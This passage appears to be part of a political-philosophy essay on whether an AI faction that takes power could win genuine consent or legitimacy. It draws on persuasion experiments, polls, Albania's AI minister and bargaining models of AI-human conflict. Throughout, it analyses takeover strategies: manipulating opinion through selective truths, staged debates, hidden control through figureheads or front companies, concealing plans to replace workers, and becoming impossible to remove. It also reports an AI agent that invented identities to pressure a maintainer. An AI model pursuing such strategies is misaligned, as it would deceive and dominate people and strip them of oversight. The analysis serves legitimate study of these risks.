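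A ruler may not know he has this kind of power. Dowding (2006), in *Three‐Dimensional Power*, distinguishes people who knowingly dominate others from those who do so without realising it, and argues that the two differ morally. An AI system trained to win people's approval might belong to either group.

### Williams on acceptance that power has produced

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that the first task of politics is to secure order, safety and trust. A ruler who does this by terrorising people becomes part of the problem that politics is meant to solve. If he also claims authority over them, telling them that they would be wrong to resist, he owes each of them a justification other than his superior strength.

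Williams added what he called the critical theory principle: people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the coercive power it is meant to justify produced that acceptance. Otherwise a ruler could make himself legitimate by drilling people until they agreed that he was. Williams thought the principle was sound but admitted that it is hard to say when power has produced a belief in the relevant sense.

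Williams tried to settle this with hypothetical questions. According to Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, one of them is whether people who were not subject to force would still accept their rulers. In an earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams asked whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, objects that the principle excludes too much. Some people accept a government because its power over others is part of their own identity. A citizen might, for example, take pride in her country's empire. The state's coercive power has then produced her acceptance without the state coercing her. Aytac would therefore revise the principle to exclude only acceptance that results from domination. This seems right about the proud citizen, though her consent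 is no evidence that the people in the colonies consent.

### A lie, a one-sided case and a school

A faction tells the technicians at a power station that a rival AI system will poison the city's water unless they accept the faction's protection. The rival does not exist. The technicians agree, and any of them could have refused without punishment. They still have not consented to the rule they are actually under, just as a patient has not consented to an operation if the surgeon lied about its purpose.

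Neither theory explains this very well. Lukes defines power over people as affecting them in a way contrary to their interests, so a lie that left the technicians better off might not count as power over them. He was attracted to the view that overriding people's autonomy always harms their interests, but leaned against it. Williams's principle concerns coercive power, and the faction might have had none when it told the lie. The principle would clearly apply once the faction used force to silence people who knew the truth.

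In another version, everything the faction says is true. It tells the technicians that power cuts have fallen by half and wages have risen, but not that it is building robots to do their jobs. A barrister also presents only one side, but the jury can judge fairly because it hears the other barrister too. The technicians' agreement would be much closer to consent if critics were free to tell them about the robots. If the faction had silenced the critics, Williams's principle would count against it, as with the lie. Lukes could not decide whether rational persuasion is a form of power, because the persuader causes people to change their minds, but they do so by accepting his reasons for themselves.

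Now suppose the technicians grew up in the faction's schools and learned from age five that people cannot govern themselves. This case fits Lukes's third dimension best. Williams's principle seems to apply too, since compulsory schooling, as Aytac points out, rests on threats such as removing children from their homes. But most states run compulsory schools, and many of these teach children to respect the state. If this alone meant that people's later acceptance didn't count, hardly any modern government would be legitimate.

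Williams's question about the origin of a belief helps distinguish good schools from bad ones. A graduate who discovers that her teachers hid every argument against the faction has more reason to reconsider her beliefs than one who was taught those arguments and rejected them. Someone who cannot find out what the alternatives are also hardly has a real option to refuse. Williams's question is still not decisive, because a sufficiently thorough education could also teach students not to mind how they came by their beliefs.

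### Experiments on AI persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of political persuasion by chatbots. It included three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

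The most advanced models shifted opinions by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. A conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. One month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what made the chatbots persuasive. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than one point. The best strategy was to tell it to provide a lot of facts and evidence, which worked 27 per cent better than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. They estimated that using ten times as much computing power to train a model would add only about 1.6 points, less than the gap they found between two versions of GPT-4o that differed in their later training.

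The more persuasive chatbots were often less accurate. The researchers' checking system rated 81 per cent of 466,769 factual claims as accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the accurate share fell from 78 to 62 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at first, and that almost 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

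However, the false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A faction with enough favourable facts might therefore persuade people just as well by telling the truth selectively. That would also make it harder to argue that its supporters had not consented.

A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers did not tell participants whether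 they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. But the AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about a minute and a half. Without these limits, it replied almost instantly with nearly 300 words and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits.

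The total number of claims in a conversation predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

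Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants their opinions again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

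### Election campaigns and propaganda on the radio

Outside the laboratory, persuaders struggle even to get people's attention. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American election campaigns. Their best estimate of the effect of canvassing, phone calls, mail and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Some early contact did change people's minds, but the effect disappeared by election day. Most voters already favored a party, and each campaign faced an opposing campaign.

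Chatbots may persuade voters better than leaflets do, but settled loyalties limit them too. Hause Lin and colleagues reported in 2025 that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters about 10 points.

A dictator can silence the other campaign, and evidence from German radio gives some idea of how much this helps him. A 2015 study by Maja Adena and colleagues compared parts of Germany with better and worse radio reception. While the Weimar government controlled political news, before 1933, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor and his party took over the broadcasts, radio increased the Nazi vote in the last competitive election and later helped the party recruit members. It also led more people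 to denounce Jews to the authorities.

The Nazis' antisemitic radio broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism, and they backfired where antisemitism had historically been weak. Radio helped the Nazis encourage people who already shared their hatred, but it was much less useful for creating that hatred in others.

David Yanagizawa-Drott studied RTLM, a Rwandan radio station that urged listeners to kill Tutsis during the 1994 genocide. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby, so he compared how many people were prosecuted for the violence in villages with and without reception. In 2014 he estimated that the broadcasts accounted for about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10 per cent of the total. Militia violence also rose in villages near those with reception, which suggests that people also influenced one another.

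Scott Straus had reached a more sceptical conclusion in 2007 after interviewing about 200 convicted perpetrators. Most said that other men had recruited them face to face, often under pressure, and did not give radio as their reason for taking part. They may have had reasons to blame others, but blaming a radio station would also have been convenient. Gordon Danning later questioned whether good reception adequately measured the station's influence. The disagreement is partly one of emphasis, since Yanagizawa-Drott also estimated that other causes accounted for about 90 per cent of participation.

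Broadcasts can also change behaviour without changing beliefs. When the authorities call for violence on air, listeners learn that they will probably not be punished for it, and the broadcast creates common knowledge much as a public ceremony does. In Germany and Rwanda, propaganda came with armed organisations that rewarded people for joining in and threatened some who did not, so neither case shows what persuasion could do alone.

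Schooling may have more lasting effects. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found in 2015 that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still far more antisemitic than other Germans half a century later. The regime had controlled schools and youth organisations, and its influence was again strongest where antisemitism was already common. An AI faction could do the same, but it would have to wait for the children to grow up.

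### From survey answers to costly obedience

Someone whose agreement with a policy rises from 45 to 58 out of 100 on a survey has changed her mind, but without giving anything up. A ruler may want her to work nights through the winter or inform on her brother. Nobody knows how much that 13-point rise would add to her sense of duty to obey.

The donation experiment comes closer, because participants gave real money. But they gave at most £1, which they had just received, and most people already approve of helping children. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which AI's effects on people's attitudes did not predict its effects on their behaviour. Conversations full of facts were the best at changing opinions but were less effective at getting people to take political action.

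A ruler would also have to keep renewing the effect. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each conversation adds *s* points and that a share *k* of the total is left by the time of the next one. After many conversations, the total just after each one settles at

s/(1 − k)

If each conversation adds 10 points and 40 per cent of the effect remains after a month, monthly conversations would hold the effect at about 17 points after each conversation and 7 just before the next. Weekly conversations, with the same rate of fading, would hold it at about 49 and 39 points. These figures assume that the hundredth conversation works as well as the first, which is unlikely, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations add up in this way. But an AI system could try this, since it could talk to millions of people every week.

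A ruler would find it harder to make people listen. Participants in the experiments had agreed to take part for money, and their conversations in the 2026 study typically lasted 14 minutes. A ruler could make such conversations compulsory or build them into the assistant that people use for work. If they were compulsory, people would be reminded whose views they were hearing. They would be less noticeable in a work assistant, and a technician who consulted it forty times a day might never think of it as propaganda.

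The faction might need to persuade only a few people, and it could study each of them for years. The finding that personal information adds less than a point offers limited reassurance here, because the chatbots had only a few demographic facts and a short statement of the participant's views. But important technicians would have more reason than most people to be suspicious. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an AI agent that invented several identities during a test in July to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

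### Whether a superhuman persuader would make consent free

Some people expect much more powerful persuasion than anything in these experiments. One commenter on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that such a system could easily manipulate public opinion to achieve any political outcome without breaking a law. Elections would then mean almost nothing. A faction with this ability could get a signature or a vote from anyone through a conversation.

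Present evidence only partly supports this claim. AI systems already persuade strangers better than experts do, and later systems may be better still. But their advantage over the best debaters disappeared when they had to write at human speed, so it seems to come more from volume than from a deeper understanding of how to change minds. People can read only so fast, which would limit an advantage based on volume. A system might eventually discover methods that don't depend on volume, but these experiments are not evidence that such methods exist.

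Other commenters in the same discussion reply that there may be many superintelligent systems, which could police one another's attempts at manipulation. One adds that the public might be easier to move towards things it would want on reflection than towards arbitrary goals. Competition between persuaders would probably limit manipulation. The AI systems in the experiments faced no opponent, and election campaigns seem to achieve little partly because they face opposing campaigns. But a faction that had defeated its rivals would have no such competition, and one that secretly controlled both sides could stage a debate between them, which might leave people more confident in their choice than if they had heard only one side.

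Distrust might protect people even if the faction had no rivals, though in experiments so far, labelling a message as written by AI has not made it less persuasive. But those labels told readers only that a machine had written the message. People may be more distrustful of a machine that rules them and is trying to get something from them, as people in occupied Europe often were of German broadcasts. People might also refuse to talk to the machine at all, which an experiment on people who have agreed to talk can't measure.

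People who rely on distrust to resist manipulation may also stop believing honest warnings from one another. A faction that wanted only acquiescence might be satisfied with a population that believed nobody. A faction that needed careful work from people would have more of a problem, since it would also want them to believe its promises and safety instructions. The more persuasive people knew the faction to be, the less reason they would have to take its word, which would make its commitment problem worse.

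A faction could keep its skill secret, but then its support would depend on nobody finding out. If the technicians at the power station discovered the robots meant to replace them, they could show one another the evidence and all learn at once that the faction had misled them. They would then have a strong reason to stop work while the faction still needed them.

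## Whether people would accept an AI ruler willingly

Support won by trickery may collapse when people discover the trick. An AI faction would be safer if people knew what it was and still preferred it to human politicians. Some people already tell pollsters they would prefer an AI to human politicians.

### Claims an AI could make

An AI would be a new kind of ruler with little custom to appeal to, so it could not claim traditional authority, the first of Weber's three types. It would need other grounds for its legitimacy.

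Of the reasons people might accept an AI ruler, the easiest to test is that it gets better results. People might well credit it if hospital queues shortened and power cuts stopped, but competence alone may not be enough. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Only 3 per cent chose the AI alone, 14 per cent chose a human alone, and 81 per cent wanted both. This may be ordinary caution, since two readers sound safer than one. A ruler whom people accept for its results also gives them little other reason to support it when results are bad.

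An AI could also claim to be impartial, since it has no relatives to favour. This should appeal most to people who distrust their current officials. Susan Miller and Lael Keiser reported in 2021 that Black Americans who learned that a police force had few Black officers rated automated decisions more favourably relative to decisions by police officers. Miller and Keiser found little sign of this among white Americans. In a survey of American adults by YouGov (2026), 32 per cent trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, and 56 per cent trusted it not much or not at all. Evidence of bias would damage the claim. So would a conflict of interest, because a faction might be neutral between two villages that wanted the same water but not between the villages and its own data centres.

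Legal appointment would matter most to officials. A tax clerk who obeys whoever lawfully holds office might obey an AI that parliament had appointed. But constitutions generally assume that ministers and judges are people, so a court could declare the appointment void.

A human figurehead would avoid that problem, as the Nawab of Arcot did for the East India Company. The figurehead would have to keep the AI's control secret, or at least appear able to refuse its orders. Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026) found that 44.7 per cent of respondents would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for things like advertisements and canvassing scripts. Voters would presumably mind more if the candidate took orders from an AI.

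Some people might be devoted to an AI. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained that they had lost a friend, and the company restored it to paying subscribers within days. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on surveys in 70 countries, found that 36.3 per cent of respondents had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. However, these attachments are mostly private. A woman's love for her assistant doesn't tell her whether her neighbours would obey it, and an update that changes its manner could end the attachment.

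### Surveys on giving AI the final decision

Few Americans want AI to make the final decision on important matters affecting people. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 per cent thought AI should have no part in it. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population, but the respondents were not a random sample.

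In the ninth round of its surveys, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like community decisions handled. Of these, 3.7 per cent chose to have an AI decide for them. Only 8.4 per cent chose to have a human decide for them, so part of the objection is to anyone else deciding. About half wanted to decide themselves, with an AI helping them understand the issues. Asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 65.8 per cent still said it should never set the rules everyone lives under.

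In the same round, 36.6 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. So roughly a third of the participants must have thought that AI could make better decisions but still not chosen to let it make them.

Young American voters gave a very different answer in the autumn of 2025. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) describes a poll of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39. According to The Washington Times (2025), respondents were asked whether, if AI continued to improve, they would support a proposal to "take power away from most human lawmakers" and let an advanced AI system control most policy decisions. Forty-one per cent supported the proposal and 49 per cent opposed it. Thirty-six per cent would let an AI determine people's rights, and 35 per cent would put it in charge of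 the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war. The Heartland Institute, a free-market group that sponsored the poll, presented the results as a warning.

Europeans seemed much less willing in October 2025, but the question was about a boss. IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) asked 3,010 adults in ten countries whether they would prefer "a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes or an AI boss who is flawless". The human was preferred by 90.3 per cent and the AI by 9.7 per cent. Four years earlier, NBC Washington reported that the same university had found 51 per cent of Europeans in favour of replacing some members of parliament with an AI. About 75 per cent of people in China agreed, while 60 per cent of Americans were opposed. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but I suspect people care more about being able to reason with a boss than with a politician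 they have never met.

Two other results from 2025 are just as hard to reconcile. In June, Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) found that 60 per cent of American adults wanted AI to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country, and 27 per cent wanted it to have some. In the Collective Intelligence Project's index for the year, 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. This figure needs some caution, because the Project's *Democracy and AI* gives 58 per cent for a different statement, that AI could make better decisions than local representatives. The Project's research director, Zarinah Agnew, gives 37 per cent for almost the same statement about government representatives.

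Answers to such questions can overstate acceptance. Pollsters ask about an AI that works as described and takes office lawfully, and people who are fed up with politicians can say yes without facing any consequences. None of these surveys asked about an AI that had seized power.

Candidates who promised to let AI decide have done badly in elections. In 2024, a man ran for Parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve", promising to vote as his chatbot's users wished, and received 179 votes. In Tama, a suburb of Tokyo, support for an "AI mayor" fell in later elections, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026).

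The surveys could also understate what people would put up with. Rutgers University reports that the share of Americans who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 per cent in November 2024 to 72 per cent in the summer of 2026, although the share who were angry about AI also rose, from 19 to 30 per cent. If governments hand over decisions gradually, nobody may ever ask the public to approve. A clerk who would vote against an AI ruler might still go to work under one if her colleagues did.

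### Experiments with human and AI decision-makers

Experiments can compare how legitimate people find a decision when only the decision-maker changes. In 2020 Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people to judge decision-making in the European Union by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. People thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say, but they rated the process and its results about as highly when politicians and AI decided together as when politicians decided alone. They tended to regard AI alone as illegitimate. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* cites a 2024 study with a similar result, in which more than 60 per cent of the sample would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in a decision and politicians the rest.

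In 2022, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found a comparable preference for human judges. Their participants thought a court case was fairer when a human decided it than when an AI did. The gap shrank if the AI gave the parties a hearing and explained its decision in terms they could follow. This fits Tyler's finding that people care about having a chance to state their case. An AI could give everyone a longer hearing than courts have time for. Participants also seemed to prefer humans largely because they believed humans were more accurate and thorough, so the preference might weaken as AI's reputation improved.

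These results suggest that a faction could gain most of the legitimacy it wanted by adding a human to each decision, even one who always agreed with the AI. But people probably approved of the mixed arrangement because they assumed the human could overrule the AI. If they learned that the human couldn't, they might judge the arrangement as they judged AI alone.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian government announced an AI minister called Diella, software that had been answering questions on the state's online services portal since January. Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* repeats the government's figure of 972,000 interactions by September. People were evidently willing to use Diella to get documents, but that does not show whether they wanted it as a minister.

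Diella's task was to award government contracts. Edi Rama, the prime minister, promised that tenders would become "100 per cent free of corruption", according to Kosmo's *Albaniens KI-Ministerin vor Gericht*. He joked that Diella had no cousins and so could not practise nepotism. He also called it his daughter and said it was very loyal to its father, which weakened the claim to impartiality. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for Diella. When the avatar addressed parliament and complained that people had called it unconstitutional, it had to use his speaking time, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

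Opposition members were angry about the speech and accused the government of using parliament for political marketing. The claim to clean government was damaged more in December, when prosecutors put the director and deputy director of the agency that runs Diella under house arrest, accusing them of steering contracts to favoured companies. In February 2026 Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued to have the minister suspended. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that she said her contract covered only the assistant on the portal.

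Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of the decrees. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) summarises them. The court described Diella as a tool for processing procurement data that has no legal personality and cannot act independently, so it was not an office-holder whose qualifications the court could examine. The court added that using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that the official to whom the law gives those powers remains responsible.

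The Albanian government kept its AI minister because the court decided that, legally, no such minister existed. The judges held that they could not review the appointment on the grounds the opposition had chosen, but they did not rule it constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

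An AI faction could learn from this case that a ministerial title is easy to get when it carries no power. To get officials to obey an AI because of its office, the faction would have to change the law or find a human to sign the orders.

### Opposition to AI companies and data centres

American hostility to AI in 2026 was partly directed at the people behind it. In March, 47 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac University that people or organisations that did not represent their interests were leading AI development, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. Only 5 per cent thought the leaders did represent them. In the 2025 Global Dialogues index, 55 per cent of people trusted AI chatbots but only about 34 per cent trusted AI companies.

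An AI faction that had escaped its developers might try to win support by presenting itself as free of the billionaires who built it. It would still need land and electricity for data centres, and requests for these are unpopular. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported them.

### Raz's argument for authority

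Popular or not, an AI ruler might have a right to rule. Joseph Raz's theory of authority, which he set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), gives the most promising argument for this. He called it the *service conception*, because an authority's job is to serve the people it directs. It has three parts:

1. An authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to its subjects.
2. It is normally justified if they act on those reasons better by following its orders than by relying on their own judgement.
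3. Its orders then replace their own weighing of those reasons, instead of adding one more reason to the pile.

Suppose several farmers share a river. Each has reason to save her crop, leave enough water for the others and keep the river from running dry before August, but none can measure the whole flow or forecast the rain. An AI system that can do both assigns each farmer hours when she may draw water. If a farmer does better by keeping to her hours than by working out a fair share herself, the system has authority over her use of the river, and she shouldn't reconsider her hours whenever she wants more water.

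A very capable AI seems to meet Raz's test easily. Raz did not require the farmer to consent, or even to understand how the AI reached its answer. If the AI could also meet the test for taxes, hospitals and roads, its authority would cover most of what governments do.

But Raz requires authority to be justified separately for each person and subject, so competence with water gives the system no authority over the farmer's religion. In some matters, it is also more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Raz also thought a political authority must be able to coordinate people in practice, so a brilliant AI that nobody obeyed would not have political authority.

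An AI faction would have trouble with the first part of the theory. If it ordered the river diverted to cool its processors, the order would be based on its own purposes, however well it understood the farmers' needs. Its great ability would help it serve the farmers only if it wanted to.

### Equality and arbitrary power

Even an AI that wanted to serve people might lack the right to rule them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) collects several reasons why. David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows better is therefore entitled to command. A doctor may know exactly what her patient should eat, but this doesn't entitle her to control his diet.

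Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on equality. People disagree about their interests and are all likely to misjudge one another's, so institutions should treat them as equals in a way they can see. A vote does this fairly well, but an AI that weighed everyone's interests perfectly in private would not, because a farmer who received less water could not tell whether it had counted her interests equally.

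A defender of AI rule could answer that democracies already give unelected experts a great deal of power. Central bankers, for example, set interest rates, and few citizens can follow their reasoning. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every decision needs a vote, but elected legislatures gave the bankers their powers and can take them away.

Philip Pettit objects to the power to interfere arbitrarily in people's lives, even if no one uses it. He considers a slave dominated even if the master is kind, because the slave is still at the master's mercy. An AI ruler that never harmed anyone would dominate its subjects in the same way if they could not effectively contest its decisions. A family that had gone hungry under an elected government might reasonably prefer an AI ruler that fed them, but on Pettit's account they would have given up their freedom from domination.

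### Checks on a ruler with far greater abilities

In a 2006 article, Raz added that people need to be able to form reliable beliefs about who meets his conditions, because otherwise they are relying on luck. Rost argues that a very large gap in ability threatens people's capacity to form such beliefs, along with most of the ways they control those who govern them.

Rost imagines an AI system with a narrow legal mandate, human institutions that can suspend it, and regular votes on whether to renew it. This is a much easier case than a faction seeking power, because the system is trying to do its job. Rost tests it on six dimensions and finds structural failures in four. Better design might fix two of them, by keeping the mandate narrow and ensuring that government could continue if the system failed. In the other two, citizens could not follow the reasons for the system's decisions and could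 not escape domination. Rost thinks these need new political theory.

If one check on power fails, others may still work. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its governor, and the government can replace him. Rost thinks all such checks would fail together under a vastly more capable ruler, because each depends on the overseers' ability to judge what the ruler is doing.

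As a hypothetical example, if each of three independent checks misses a serious abuse 20 per cent of the time, all three miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if all three depend on the same committee understanding the same report, all three miss it 20 per cent of the time.

People would also find it harder to judge the ruler by its results. If it changes the whole economy, they have no comparison to show how they would have fared without it. It may be able to improve the figures they use to judge it without improving their lives. They could look for better figures, but working out whether those measure the right things might require abilities they lack.

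Rost is probably too pessimistic about decisions with visible results, because people can often check an answer they could not have found. The farmer who can't forecast the river can still see whether her field is dry. The worry is better founded when a decision's effects take decades to appear, or when the ruler controls the instruments and records. Rost accepts that several AI systems with different aims might check one another, which would change the analysis. People would then need a way to tell whether the systems were colluding.

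People who can judge an AI ruler may still be unable to remove it. The Romans sometimes gave a dictator full authority for up to six months, and according to tradition Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days in 458 BC. Rost points out that a dictator had only a limited advantage over other Romans and faced real consequences if he stayed on. An AI system that could defeat any attempt to remove it would face no such consequences. People might choose such a ruler in a free election, but they could withdraw their consent later only if it let them.

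## When an AI faction would need human consent

An AI ruler that nobody could remove might still let people refuse it if it had a reason to care about their answer, most obviously that it needed something from them. An AI faction's needs would depend on which machines it controlled and whether anyone could still fight it.

### A faction without robots

A faction made only of software could do much of a government's office work in late 2026. But people would still have to generate its electricity, replace its processors and arrest its enemies. It would need active help from all these workers, and from the farmers and lorry drivers who keep them fed.

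An AI faction would need nearly everyone to acquiesce, because a few people can damage a power grid. In April 2013, gunmen shot at an electricity substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. The utility rerouted power and avoided a large blackout. A faction's enemies could attack many substations at once, and if the faction had no robots, it would have to find human guards.

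Sharp's argument about withdrawing cooperation is strongest here, but the faction could still get the work done through wages, threats or deception. It might pay people through an ordinary company and never tell them who controlled it, in which case they could neither consent to the faction's rule nor refuse it. The faction would have good reason to stay hidden, since an open claim to rule would invite a strike.

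### A faction that needs the economy for some years

Suppose instead that the faction has robots that can guard buildings and fight, but people still make the chips and repair most of the grid. The faction can punish saboteurs itself, so it can force most people to acquiesce. It needs collaboration only from people whose jobs the robots can't do and from those workers' suppliers. There may be millions of these people at first, but only thousands a few years later.

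These workers would lose their leverage over time, so a strike that might stop the faction this year might achieve nothing in five years. The workers would do best to strike early or demand something the faction couldn't take back. The faction would want to hide how close it was to replacing them. It could also stockpile processors, which last for years, and wait out a strike at the chip factories.

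In the meantime the faction might pay these workers generously, keep their parliament open and promise them pensions for life, and the workers would have to decide whether to believe that promise.

### A faction with a rival

Human help can be useful even to a faction that does all its own work, if it has a rival. Suppose two factions each have a strength of 100, and humans can add 10 to either one, perhaps by giving it access to their power stations. If the odds of winning follow relative strength, human help raises a faction's chance from 50 per cent to 110/210, or about 52 per cent. If the stronger side always wins, the same help guarantees victory.

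Economists often describe such contests with the formula

chance of winning = aᵐ / (aᵐ + bᵐ)

where a and b are the two sides' strengths and m measures how much an advantage in strength counts. When m is 1, the odds follow relative strength. As m grows, the result gets closer to a certain win for the stronger side. The table shows how human help changes the chances of a faction with a strength of 100:

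| How strength decides the contest | Against a rival of 100 | Against a rival of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds follow relative strength (m = 1) | 50% to 52% | 40% to 42% |
| An advantage counts for much more (m = 10) | 50% to 72% | 2% to 4% |
| The stronger side always wins | 50% to 100% | No change from 0% |

Human support therefore helps an AI faction most when the contest is close enough for a small advantage to decide it. It helps little or not at all against a much stronger rival.

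People can also threaten to help the other side, as the Nawab of Arcot did when he asked the British for troops. If two factions are equally strong and the odds follow relative strength, a faction has a 52 per cent chance with human help and a 48 per cent chance if its rival gets that help. The difference is about twice what the faction would gain from the help if people would otherwise stay neutral. A faction that couldn't win people over might settle for their neutrality, which is a form of acquiescence. It would want collaboration only from those who could supply the extra strength, who might be the staff of a few chip factories.

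The factions might also agree not to fight. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe a war between humans and AIs that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both would do better to split everything equally. The same arithmetic applies to two AI factions. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers AI agents that can constrain their own later behaviour and let each other verify the constraints. Two factions with that ability could divide the world between them, and neither would then need human help against the other.

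### A faction that needs nobody

A self-sufficient faction that human resistance could not hurt would need nothing from people, not even their acquiescence. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power because the costs of conflict shrink as one side becomes much stronger. He compares the extreme case to humans stepping on ant-hills.

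An AI would have to be extremely powerful to do without human consent. Salib and Goldstein argue that it would need to be almost certain of winning, with cheap weapons that killed people but left the world's resources intact. It would also have to act too fast for people to destroy those resources out of spite. A faction might run its own mines and factories long before it had that much power. It would then have no use for human workers, but it would still want people to leave its power lines alone.

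### Why promises lose their backing

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which he illustrates with two gunslingers. Each would most like to kill the other by stealth, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to shoot him in the back. Repeated dealings can keep a trader honest because a customer he cheats won't come back, but they don't restrain a gunslinger, since the man he kills can't retaliate.

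A similar problem arises when one side is getting stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large and rapid shifts in power can cause war even when both sides know everything relevant about each other. Suppose humans and an AI faction would each have a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, and that war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each side could then expect 40 per cent from fighting. The faction offers humans half of all resources if they keep the peace, which would leave both sides better off than war.

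But everyone can see that in a few years the faction's chance of winning will be 80 per cent. It could then expect 64 per cent from a war, so it would no longer accept half, and humans could keep at most 36 per cent. If humans care mostly about the long run, they should fight now for an expected 40 per cent. If the faction's chance would rise only to 70 per cent, humans could keep up to 44 per cent and would do better to accept peace.

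For people who give the future almost as much weight as the present, war is the better choice when

Δ(1 − d) > d

where Δ is the fall in their chance of winning and d is the share of resources that war destroys. In this example, the limit is a fall of 25 percentage points. Powell's model lets the declining side make the offers, so it keeps everything that peace saves. If the faction could dictate terms, people would get less. And once the faction was certain to win, they could keep at most the 20 per cent that a war would destroy. If it could win without destroying anything, they would have no bargaining power left.

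Fearon points out that the declining side in such a case fears the peace it will have to accept later, and not necessarily an attack. People in this position might strike or fight while they still could, even if the faction had never threatened them.

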